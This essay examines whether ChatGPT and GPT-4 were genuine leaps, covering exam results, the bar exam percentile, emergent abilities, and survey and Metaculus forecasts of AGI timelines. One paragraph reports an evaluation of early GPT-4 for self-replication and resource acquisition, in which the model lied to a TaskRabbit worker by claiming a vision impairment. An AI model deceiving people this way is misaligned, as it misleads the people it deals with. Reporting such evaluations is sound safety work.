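OpenAI offered developers a GPT-3.5 model from March 2022, more than eight months before ChatGPT. AIwire (2022) described GPT-3.5 as a series of models trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021, and reported that ChatGPT was based on one of them, text-davinci-003. OpenAI said in its post only that the base model belonged to the series, so it is uncertain how much ChatGPT improved on the best model developers could already use. They did at least have access to a closely related model.

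GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 but was not released for another seven months, and nobody could buy access to it in that time. Most of its training text dated from September 2021 or earlier, so its knowledge was about eighteen months out of date when the public first used it.

OpenAI says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes to GPT-4 before releasing it, partly because it worried about starting a race among developers. It also hired expert forecasters to estimate how different ways of releasing the model would affect the pace of the industry. They predicted that waiting another six months and announcing the model more quietly would each reduce the acceleration. OpenAI added that it had learned from recent releases that a quiet announcement achieves little when people can easily try the new abilities. ChatGPT fits this pattern, since OpenAI released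 it as a modest research preview and people could easily try it.

### GPT-4's launch results

Most readers in March 2023 heard about GPT-4 through its exam results. OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a large set of exams designed for people, as well as standard benchmarks. The improvement was large but very uneven:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149, about the 40th percentile | 163, about the 88th percentile |
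| AP Calculus BC (school exam, marked out of 5) | 1 | 4 |
| US biology olympiad semifinal, out of 150 | 43 | 87 |
| Graduate Record Examination, writing, out of 6 | 4 | 4 |
| AP English Literature, out of 5 | 2 | 2 |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest, out of 150 | 36 | 30 |
| Hard programming problems from Leetcode | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics word problems) | 57.1% | 92.0% |

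GPT-4 improved most on tests of knowledge and short reasoning. It didn't improve at all on the writing exams, and it still failed almost all of the hard programming problems. The GSM-8K comparison overstates GPT-4's gain, because OpenAI had put part of that benchmark's training set into GPT-4's training data and let GPT-4, but not GPT-3.5, write out its reasoning before answering. The gain on MMLU is more convincing, because when OpenAI translated the test, GPT-4 beat the previous English-language record in 24 of 26 other languages.

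The two models differed less in ordinary use than on exams. OpenAI collected 5,214 prompts from users and showed people an answer from each model without saying which was which. People preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts. That is a clear improvement, but someone with a simple request, such as a birthday poem, might well not have noticed it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) explains little of GPT-4's exam results. The model did equally well on multiple-choice questions, on average, before and after RLHF, so this ability came mainly from pretraining. Before RLHF, GPT-4's confidence in an answer matched its chance of being right quite closely, but afterwards the match was much worse. ChatGPT's release had therefore given the public the benefits of better tuning, to which GPT-4 added those of better pretraining.

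OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size, training compute or training data, citing competition and safety. Outsiders could see how much better GPT-4 was, but not how much of the gain came from spending more and how much from better methods. This made forecasting harder, because a company that relies on spending more will eventually reach the limit of its budget, while one that has found a better method can keep improving without spending more.

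The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, also tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves to new computers and acquire money and other resources. They could not do so effectively. In one trial, the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it falsely replied that it had a vision impairment. The group's result was preliminary because it could not train the model further for such tasks or test the final version.

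### The bar exam percentile

The exam result that drew the most attention was GPT-4's claimed top 10% score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. Martínez (2024) tried to trace this figure in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. OpenAI's report gives no source for it, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. GPT-4 scored 298, and the claim was most likely based on an Illinois chart for the state's February 2019 exam, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

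February is an unusual time to sit the exam. Most of the candidates have already failed in July, and they get lower marks. Half of the July candidates in Illinois scored above about 282, while half of the February candidates scored above about 264. Martínez compared GPT-4's score with several other groups:

| Comparison group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 48th |
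| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th to 48th | 15th |

The last two rows depend on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve, and Martínez gives two different figures, 45 and 48, for the group that passed. He reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how the original team marked the essays, so the total of 298 is also somewhat doubtful. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who ran the original test reject his lower percentile.

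Martínez is more persuasive on the choice of comparison group, since a group made up largely of people who have failed the exam before is an odd standard for a lawyer. He also rightly calls GPT-4's result an impressive leap over GPT-3.5. It is remarkable for a model to score around the middle of newly qualified lawyers on the bar exam. But the claim that it had outperformed nine in ten candidates made the advance look larger than it was, and a bar exam measures only part of what lawyers do.

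### Free access and a chat window

There is a good case that ChatGPT suddenly let people see existing technology in the winter of 2022, rather than that the technology itself suddenly changed. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in January 2023 that ChatGPT's underlying techniques were not particularly innovative. He thought it was well put together, and pointed out that several other companies had very similar technology.

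The people who built ChatGPT partly agreed. Jan Leike, an OpenAI researcher who worked on it, attributed its success to the conversational format, the easy access and the model's tendency to be helpful. His colleague John Schulman added that it was better at inferring what users meant, and that they could get what they wanted by going back and forth with it. Schulman had expected it to gain a following, but not to reach mainstream popularity. He and the colleagues who had bet on a much smaller audience had worked with such models for a long time, which must have made it hard to imagine using one for the first time.

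The dates also support this explanation. Developers had access to a GPT-3.5 model from March 2022, and the public paid almost no attention. When OpenAI put a similar model on a free website in November, a million people used it within five days. A change in the model alone could hardly explain the difference in response.

But OpenAI introduced the price, the chat window and the extra training together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the response. The InstructGPT experiments suggest that the training mattered a good deal, since the contractors had equal access to every model they compared and still strongly preferred the tuned ones. LeCun was judging whether the methods were new to researchers. Even if he was right, a combination of known methods could still give the public something it had never been able to use before.

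Wider access also can't explain GPT-4's exam results. OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same exams, and GPT-4 did much better on most of them.

### Abilities that appear at a threshold

Some researchers thought that larger models gain certain abilities abruptly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they found dozens of apparent cases. In these cases, test scores stay near the level of guessing as models grow, then rise well above it past some threshold. A forecaster who extrapolated from the smaller models' scores would miss the rise.

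One test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and neither did Chinchilla. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3's basic design was at fault and suggested trying a different one. Their explanation was sensible, but further scaling proved it wrong. Google's PaLM kept essentially the same design and scored well above chance at 540 billion parameters, although its 62-billion-parameter version did not.

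Useful techniques can also have size thresholds. Asking a model to reason step by step improved on ordinary prompting only at around 100 billion parameters. One early study found that training on instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only much larger ones. But another group soon got instruction training to work in smaller models of a different design, and OpenAI's raters liked an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues warn that the threshold for an ability can change with data quality and training method.

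If abilities appear this way, GPT-4 might have seemed sudden because it had crossed several thresholds at once. The jump from 1 to 4 on the calculus exam looks like an example, but two models aren't enough to establish a threshold, since a straight line, a gentle curve and a sudden jump can all fit two points. Telling these apart would require scores from several models in between, trained in the same way.

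### All-or-nothing scoring

A team at Stanford University argued in 2023 that the thresholds came mostly from the way researchers marked the tests. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, start from the smooth fall in loss that the scaling laws describe. As the loss falls, the probability p that a model gets any one token right rises smoothly. But many tests give a mark only if the whole answer is correct. If the answer has n tokens and errors are independent, the chance of getting the mark is roughly

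accuracy ≈ pⁿ

For an answer of 20 tokens, the results are:

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of right tokens out of 20 | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

Between the first row and the third, the model gets three more tokens right on average, which is a modest improvement. Its score on the test rises about thirtyfold, from 1% to 36%. Anyone who saw only the last column would think that the model had suddenly acquired an ability. (Errors are not really independent, as the team acknowledges, but the formula gives curves much like the published ones.)

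"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Larger models seemed to acquire arithmetic abruptly when only fully correct answers counted, but performance improved smoothly with size when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong digits. On much longer tests, even the smallest models got answers fully right more often than chance would predict. A test with only a hundred questions would usually miss this, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries would most likely score zero.

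Schaeffer and colleagues then examined the abilities that others had labelled emergent on BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92% of the cases involved one of two all-or-nothing measures, which were whether the model's answer exactly matched the right one and whether it picked the right option from a list. They also created new "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by scoring the networks harshly enough.

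Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. On six of their BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss improved in small models even while the scores stayed near chance. They still considered the explanation incomplete, because many of the jumps occurred in classification tasks, which don't require long answers where errors can add up. The Stanford team replied that multiple-choice scoring can also produce jumps, because a model gets no credit for raising the probability of the right option from 10% to 30% if another option remains ahead. On such tasks, the jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared when the team used the Brier score, which gives credit for every increase in the probability of the right option.

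Later experiments have not always supported the Stanford team. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models saved at different points in training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Scores began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level, even with the Brier score or the probability of the right answer as the measure. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On an addition task, their results fell into two clusters, one good and one bad, even with a continuous measure of error. That measure rates each answer by its worst token, so it is still partly as strict as all-or-nothing marking, but it has no cut-off that could produce two clusters by itself.

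*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not others. This seems the fairest reading, though some of the evidence for real jumps comes from changes within a single training run. A model may learn something abruptly during training even if the finished model does not differ abruptly from the next larger one. Users of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 experienced the difference between finished models.

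OpenAI had better evidence about GPT-4 than outsiders did, because it had trained a series of smaller models with the same methods. Shortly after the main run started, it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. It also predicted results on HumanEval, where a program either passes its tests or fails, from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. That prediction assumed that the average negative logarithm of the pass rate across a set of problems falls as a power of compute.

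This quantity can fall steadily while the pass rate seems to jump. If a single problem has a pass rate of 1%, the negative logarithm is 4.6. Halving that number raises the pass rate to 10%, and halving it twice more raises the rate to 32% and then 56%. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and its predictions were good for all but the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than expected.

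So at least one all-or-nothing result was predictable, which supports the Stanford team. But OpenAI had left out the 15 hardest problems, because the method extrapolates from the pass rates of small models, and those can't be measured if a small model never succeeds in any feasible number of attempts. OpenAI also admitted that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, larger models had been getting worse at judging whether a bet had been worth taking, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

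Smooth improvement on an underlying measure also gives only limited reassurance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, points out that people often care about the all-or-nothing result. A program that is nearly right may not run at all, so its user can reasonably see a sudden change when programs begin to work. The paper also suggests that researchers may be finding the smooth measure only after the jump has shown them which ability to examine. Such a measure gives warning only if someone chooses the right task beforehand and tests small models on it many times. OpenAI did this for short Python programs before GPT-4 had finished training, but it published the predictions only on the day it released the model.

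## How forecasts of advanced AI moved in 2023, and how they have fared since

In October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to outdo people at every task by 2047. Researchers who answered the same question in the summer of 2022 had given 2060. Their dates for individual tasks barely changed, though people often cite the large shift over about fourteen months as proof that ChatGPT shocked the experts. Some of the 2023 forecasts can now be checked. The Metaculus crowd moved its forecast too far on at least one question, while researchers seem to have moved theirs too little on several others.

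### Thirteen years for HLMI, one year for the average task

The figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, sends it to people who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports both the 2022 and 2023 results.

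The main question concerned high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They asked different respondents a second question about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

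| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance by | – | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, 50% chance by | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

(AI Impacts first published the 2022 median for HLMI as 2059. Small changes to its code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060, so some accounts give the change as twelve years.)

The 10% year moved only from 2029 to 2027, so a planner already using it in 2022 would have had much less reason to change course than one using the median. The forecast date for full automation moved 48 years earlier, but more than half of that change reversed a 28-year delay added between 2016 and 2022.

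In 2023 the median answer to the second question, about occupations, was 69 years later than the 2047 median for the first, about tasks. The gap was more than sixty years in all three surveys. The two answers ought to be similar, because occupations are made up of tasks, and it's hard to see which occupation would remain once machines could do every task better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, but they point out that respondents to the second question first had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates later.

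Respondents also forecast 39 narrower tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year of deciding to. They expected all but six to be feasible within ten years. The median was about 7 years for a story or novel good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list and about 4 years for a song indistinguishable from a particular artist's new work, according to IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024). The 2024 preprint of the survey paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, gives the six slower ones:

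| Task | Years until a 50% chance, from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Work out the equations governing a virtual world after spending time in it | 12 |
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

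AI Impacts had also asked researchers about 32 of the 39 tasks in 2022. The forecast dates for these tasks moved earlier by 1.0 year on average, though 11 moved later. Of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in 2023 than in 2016.

The forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, while the dates for individual tasks moved only one year earlier, partly because the tasks were already expected sooner. If researchers in 2022 expected a task in ten years, moving its date one year earlier would leave a wait of a little under eight years by October 2023, about a fifth shorter. The wait for HLMI shrank from 37 years to 24, or by about a third. As proportions of the wait, the two changes still differ, but by much less than they do in years.

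Another part is that machines had already done some of the tasks. Piper and her co-author name two from the mid-2022 survey, which were writing an essay for a high school history class and answering factual but open-ended questions better than an expert when the answers are easy to find on Google. The experts expected both to take years, but Piper and her co-author judge that ChatGPT and GPT-4 achieved them within months. AI Impacts kept its old tasks on the list whether or not a machine could now do them, and the question asks how many years from now a task will become feasible. The earliest possible answer in October 2023 was therefore the day of the survey, more than a year later than the earliest possible answer in 2022. As a result, the average of 1.0 year understates how far opinion moved on tasks that machines had mastered between the surveys.

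### How AI Impacts turns answers into a date

No respondent in particular said 2047. The date comes from a calculation, and other reasonable calculations would give other dates.

Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to them, which in this use is a smooth curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises towards 100%. Two numbers fix its shape and its spread, so it generally runs close to the three points without passing exactly through them. The researchers then average the curves:

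F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

Here n is the number of respondents, and Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i assigns to the event happening within t years. The published median is the value of t at which F(t) reaches 50%.

If three people give chances of 95%, 40% and 15% for HLMI by 2047, the average is 50%, so the group's median year is 2047, even though two of the three have later medians. In this way, a few people who are very sure of an early date can make the group's median earlier. The gamma curve also can't represent the view that HLMI may never happen, because it always approaches 100%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement.

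The wording mattered even more. Half of the respondents saw fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years. The others saw fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied the probabilities. For HLMI, the first group's answers gave a 50% chance in 17 years (2040) and the second group's in 34 years (2057). Nobody knows which version is more accurate, and AI Impacts gives them equal weight, which produces 24 years, or the published date of 2047.

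Changing the question's wording moved the date by seventeen years, more than the thirteen years it moved between the surveys. That is a good reason to distrust any single date, but wording doesn't explain the change between surveys, because AI Impacts used both versions in both. Even the half of respondents whose version produced later dates in 2023 gave a shorter wait than the combined 37 years of 2022. Among respondents who saw fixed probabilities, a statistical test found that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in ten thousand times if opinion had not changed.

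### Who answered

The survey doesn't follow the same people from year to year, so a different mix of respondents could shift the date without anyone changing their mind. The 2022 survey went to researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, while the 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal. Respondents' backgrounds also matter, since those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than everyone else. Grace and colleagues looked separately at the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences, 58% of the total, and found their opinions very similar to those of the full group, so the added venues probably don't explain the thirteen-year shift.

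Of those invited to take the survey, 17% responded in 2022 and 15% in 2023. In a comment on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that AI Impacts paid people to answer, and that 95% of those who started in 2023 finished. The dispute is mainly about the survey's questions on human extinction. For the dates, the one clear imbalance that AI Impacts found was that people who had studied in Asia were less likely than average to respond. A fully representative group would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier year rather than a later one.

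More broadly, the researchers surveyed may not know when advanced AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about their own subject. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. The rest gave something closer to an educated first guess, which recent news can easily sway, and there was a great deal of AI news in 2023.

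### Researchers who changed their minds, and two who didn't

Some well-known researchers described how their own views had changed. These accounts have an advantage over the survey because we know the same person held both views. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had long expected slow progress, said in an interview that he had thought it would be "hundreds of years before anything even remotely like a human mind" appeared. He then watched computers learn to translate, answer difficult questions and write poetry. He said the speed of this progress had "completely caught me off guard", and he compared his feeling to terror at an approaching tsunami.

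Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural network research, told a US Senate committee that he and many others had been "surprised by the giant leap realized by systems like ChatGPT". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes a later talk in which he said that researchers had expected AI in "decades or centuries" and that it might now take only a few years. Geoffrey Hinton, another founder, left Google in the spring of 2023. He told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. In 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. To give that figure, he must think it quite possible that such systems will exist by the mid-2030s.

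Piper's co-author, who gave grants for AI research, heard similar things in private from many academics. Several were surprised by GPT-4's programming and reasoning even though they had already used the free version of ChatGPT. This suggests that ChatGPT and GPT-4 each caused a separate surprise that winter. But people are more likely to repeat stories about changed minds, so we can't infer from these remarks how common the experience was.

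Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and knew the technology as well as they did, didn't follow them. He argues that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that planning requires because they learn from text alone, and that making them larger won't fix this. In September 2026 the magazine *Alliancy* reported that he still called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of the field, argues that a system trained to predict text can't reliably tell what is true and will keep inventing facts. That same month, according to the newspaper *Expansión*, he disputed claims that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI.

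The disagreement is partly about what an impressive result shows. Hofstadter had treated fluent translation and conversation as signs that a humanlike mind was near, so when machines managed both, he concluded that one was near. LeCun and Marcus concluded that those abilities require less of a mind than people had assumed. GPT-4's exam results fit either conclusion. LeCun's claim is only about language models, so it would still be right if human-level AI arrived soon by a different method, but wrong if a language model, or a system built mostly from one, reached that level first.

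### Metaculus since March 2023

Metaculus forecasts are easier to score because they come with written conditions and dates. Its question on "weakly general AI" requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, an old contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a test of which noun a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, from images of the pages;
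- explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, after less than 100 hours of play.

On 24 March 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release, the crowd expected this in a little over two years, according to *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, an undated article from about that spring, gives January 2026. It also gives the dates from a year earlier, which allows a comparison with those from just before ChatGPT:

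| When the crowd made the forecast | Weak AGI | AGI, harder definition |
|---|---|---|
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| About spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Over the year to spring 2023, the forecast date for the weaker AI milestone moved almost seventeen years earlier, but about fourteen years of that shift came before ChatGPT's release. After the release, the date for the harder milestone moved around nine years earlier. (Grace and colleagues quote a Metaculus median of 2039 for 2023, which is probably from early in the year.) Someone who saw only the dates for spring 2022 and spring 2023 could easily credit ChatGPT with the whole change.

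January 2026 passed without the event, and in July 2026 about 1,800 forecasters put the date at August 2028. That was still a little over two years away, as the forecast date had been in March 2023. A well-judged median should pass without the event about half the time, so one miss doesn't prove the forecasting was bad. But the crowd itself decided that its date had been too early, and moved it to about two and a half years after The Decoder's figure.

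AI in general may still have progressed at least as fast as the crowd had expected. One system must do all four things, so a single awkward requirement can delay the question's resolution, and a laboratory has little commercial reason to build a system that masters a 1980s video game. David Mathers, a participant in the 2023 discussion, noted that none of the four would change the world by itself, and that people were using them as a stand-in for abilities that would. By 2026 the four tasks may have become a poor measure of those abilities.

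There were also reasons for caution in 2023. Another participant, Vasco Grilo, had collected Metaculus's Brier scores. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A year before the answers were known, the crowd's forecasts averaged 0.145 on questions of all kinds but 0.254 on questions about AI, slightly worse than the 0.25 a person would score by always answering 50%. The AI score covered only 13 questions, though, and a weighted forecast that Metaculus calculates from the same predictions did much better on them, scoring 0.107.

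One sceptic in the discussion predicted that there would be no AGI for ten years and that a speculative bubble would burst once people saw the limits of the technology. Another reader said in November 2025 that this forecast still looked good. The ten years run until 2033, a few months after the date Metaculus now gives for the harder definition.

### The 2024 survey and the 2026 panel

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the median for HLMI had moved to 2042 and the median for full automation of labour to 2098. The forecast wait for HLMI had shrunk from 45 years to 18 in eight years. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got a 10% response rate, lower than before. It thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the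 leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws invitees from.

After 2023, the two best-known series of forecasts moved in opposite directions. Researchers moved their date for HLMI from 2047 to 2042, while the Metaculus crowd pushed both of its dates back, with the one for the more demanding kind of AI going from 2031 to 2032. This narrowed the gap between the two groups from sixteen years to ten. The two groups forecast different events, and the researchers' answers are a year and a half older than the crowd's, but it looks as though the researchers reacted too little in 2023 and the crowd slightly too much.

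The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters several times a year. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a round from April and May 2026 that used a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the experts' median year for its arrival is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

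Without that condition, the dates would be later. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, so the typical expert's unconditional median must be later than 2050. This is hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts survey, where researchers expected machines to do *every* task, including physical ones, by 2042. The panel's higher standard of skill may explain some of the gap, but different groups of experts asked in different ways may simply give different answers, as the halves of the 2023 survey did.

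Readers can also mistake what the panel is predicting. In one question, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later say that each fitted best. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, which is different from giving that scenario a 23% chance. The institute first reported the figure as the probability of rapid progress but corrected the wording after complaints, according to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

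The panel's short-range forecasts are easier to interpret. They use the time horizon, a measure from the research non-profit METR. It is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the superforecasters 3.5 and members of the public 3. Earlier that month, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months. At that rate, it would reach between five and six and a half hours by the end of December. All three groups' forecasts therefore implied a marked slowdown.

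The median forecast for when AI would reach eight-hour horizons was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected advanced AI much later than experts did. They now expect eight-hour horizons sooner than experts do, and AGI slightly sooner.

### Too much on some questions, too little on others

Over the last year and a half, most people have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. The heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well. In March 2025, Todd himself had argued that there was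 a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company publicity. He now thinks his figures for the end of 2026 were too low.

In competition mathematics, a cautious judgement went out of date within months. The AI Index, a widely read annual review of the field, reported in April 2024 that AI still trailed people. Three months later, as Grace and colleagues note, a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In harder mathematics, researchers in 2023 gave AI an even chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2050. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts in 2025 about the chance by 2040, a quarter said 81% or more and another quarter said 30% or less. Many of these experts clearly expected a solution well before the 2023 researchers did, though they still disagreed with one another.

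Accurate short-term forecasts don't settle when HLMI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that they had predicted 2025 about equally well. Those with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that chance could explain. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still be decades apart on AGI, because they disagree about how much high scores will change research and the economy. The underestimates that Todd found are therefore good evidence that people should expect faster progress on benchmarks, but weaker evidence for any particular year of HLMI.

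The most recent revisions have been as abrupt as those of 2023. The AI Futures Project, a small group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, forecasts when an AI company would rather dismiss all of its human researchers than give up its automated ones. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member with the earliest dates, put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced that they all now thought it likely to happen in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slowed development. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI. The blogger TheZvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the chance for 2027 is substantial but below 50%. He also thinks that many of those revising their forecasts were making changes they should have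 made months earlier, and that some were now going too far.

Outsiders can't easily judge who is right about November's revisions. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to produce the estimate, but the company removed the most important evidence from the published report because it could have helped competitors. As with GPT-4 in 2022, the best evidence is inside the company, so anyone who changes a forecast because of METR's report has to trust the four researchers' reading of data that outsiders haven't seen.

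## Whether a surprise should change how much time people think they have

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their estimated date for HLMI thirteen years earlier, but that revision didn't change when HLMI will actually arrive, if it ever does. For most people, ChatGPT's launch was new evidence about the arrival date. The launch may also have attracted money that brought the date closer, but that would be a change in the technology and is a separate question. As evidence, the launch gave people reason to revise their estimates only if they learned something new from it, so two people could rightly revise their timelines by very different amounts.

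### One launch, two observers

Suppose that at the start of 2022 a civil servant has two cases in mind. If AI progress is fast, her country will need a certain safeguard in 2035, and if progress is slow, it will need the safeguard in 2050. She gives the fast case 20% and the slow case 80%. She also thinks that a system as good as ChatGPT has a 60% chance of appearing by the end of 2022 in the fast case, and a 10% chance in the slow one. When ChatGPT appears, she can apply Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities after new evidence:

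P(fast | ChatGPT) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%

Her probability for the fast case triples, and her median year moves from 2050 to 2035. But neither of the two dates has changed, and if the fast case is true in December, it was already true in January.

Suppose a programmer started with the same probabilities but had been using GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's developer service since March 2022, and made this calculation that spring. In November he learned only that OpenAI had trained a similar model for conversation and put it on a free website, which was likely in either case. If he gives that a 90% chance in the fast case and 80% in the slow one, his probability of the fast case rises from 60% to 63%. The million users in five days may have astonished him, but that should mostly change his view of how readily people take up such tools.

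Participants in the online discussion *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* argued about this in the spring of 2023. One participant said critics of the new forecasts kept saying that people should have expected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all along, because insiders had known for three years what such models could do. He replied that most people had no way to know. He said that before the public release, AI news had the same breathless tone as cryptocurrency scams, and that people could only distinguish GPT-4, which worked, from IBM's Watson, which in his view didn't, by using them. His reply fits the formula, because excited headlines were about as likely in the slow case as in the fast one, so a sensible reader in 2021 would have learned little from them.

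The civil servant's result depends heavily on her 10% estimate of the chance that a ChatGPT-like system would appear even under slow progress. If that chance were 30%, her probability for the fast case would rise only to 33%, and her median would stay at 2050. Much of the disagreement between Hofstadter and LeCun is over how large this chance is, since LeCun thinks machines can converse fluently while still far from human-level intelligence.

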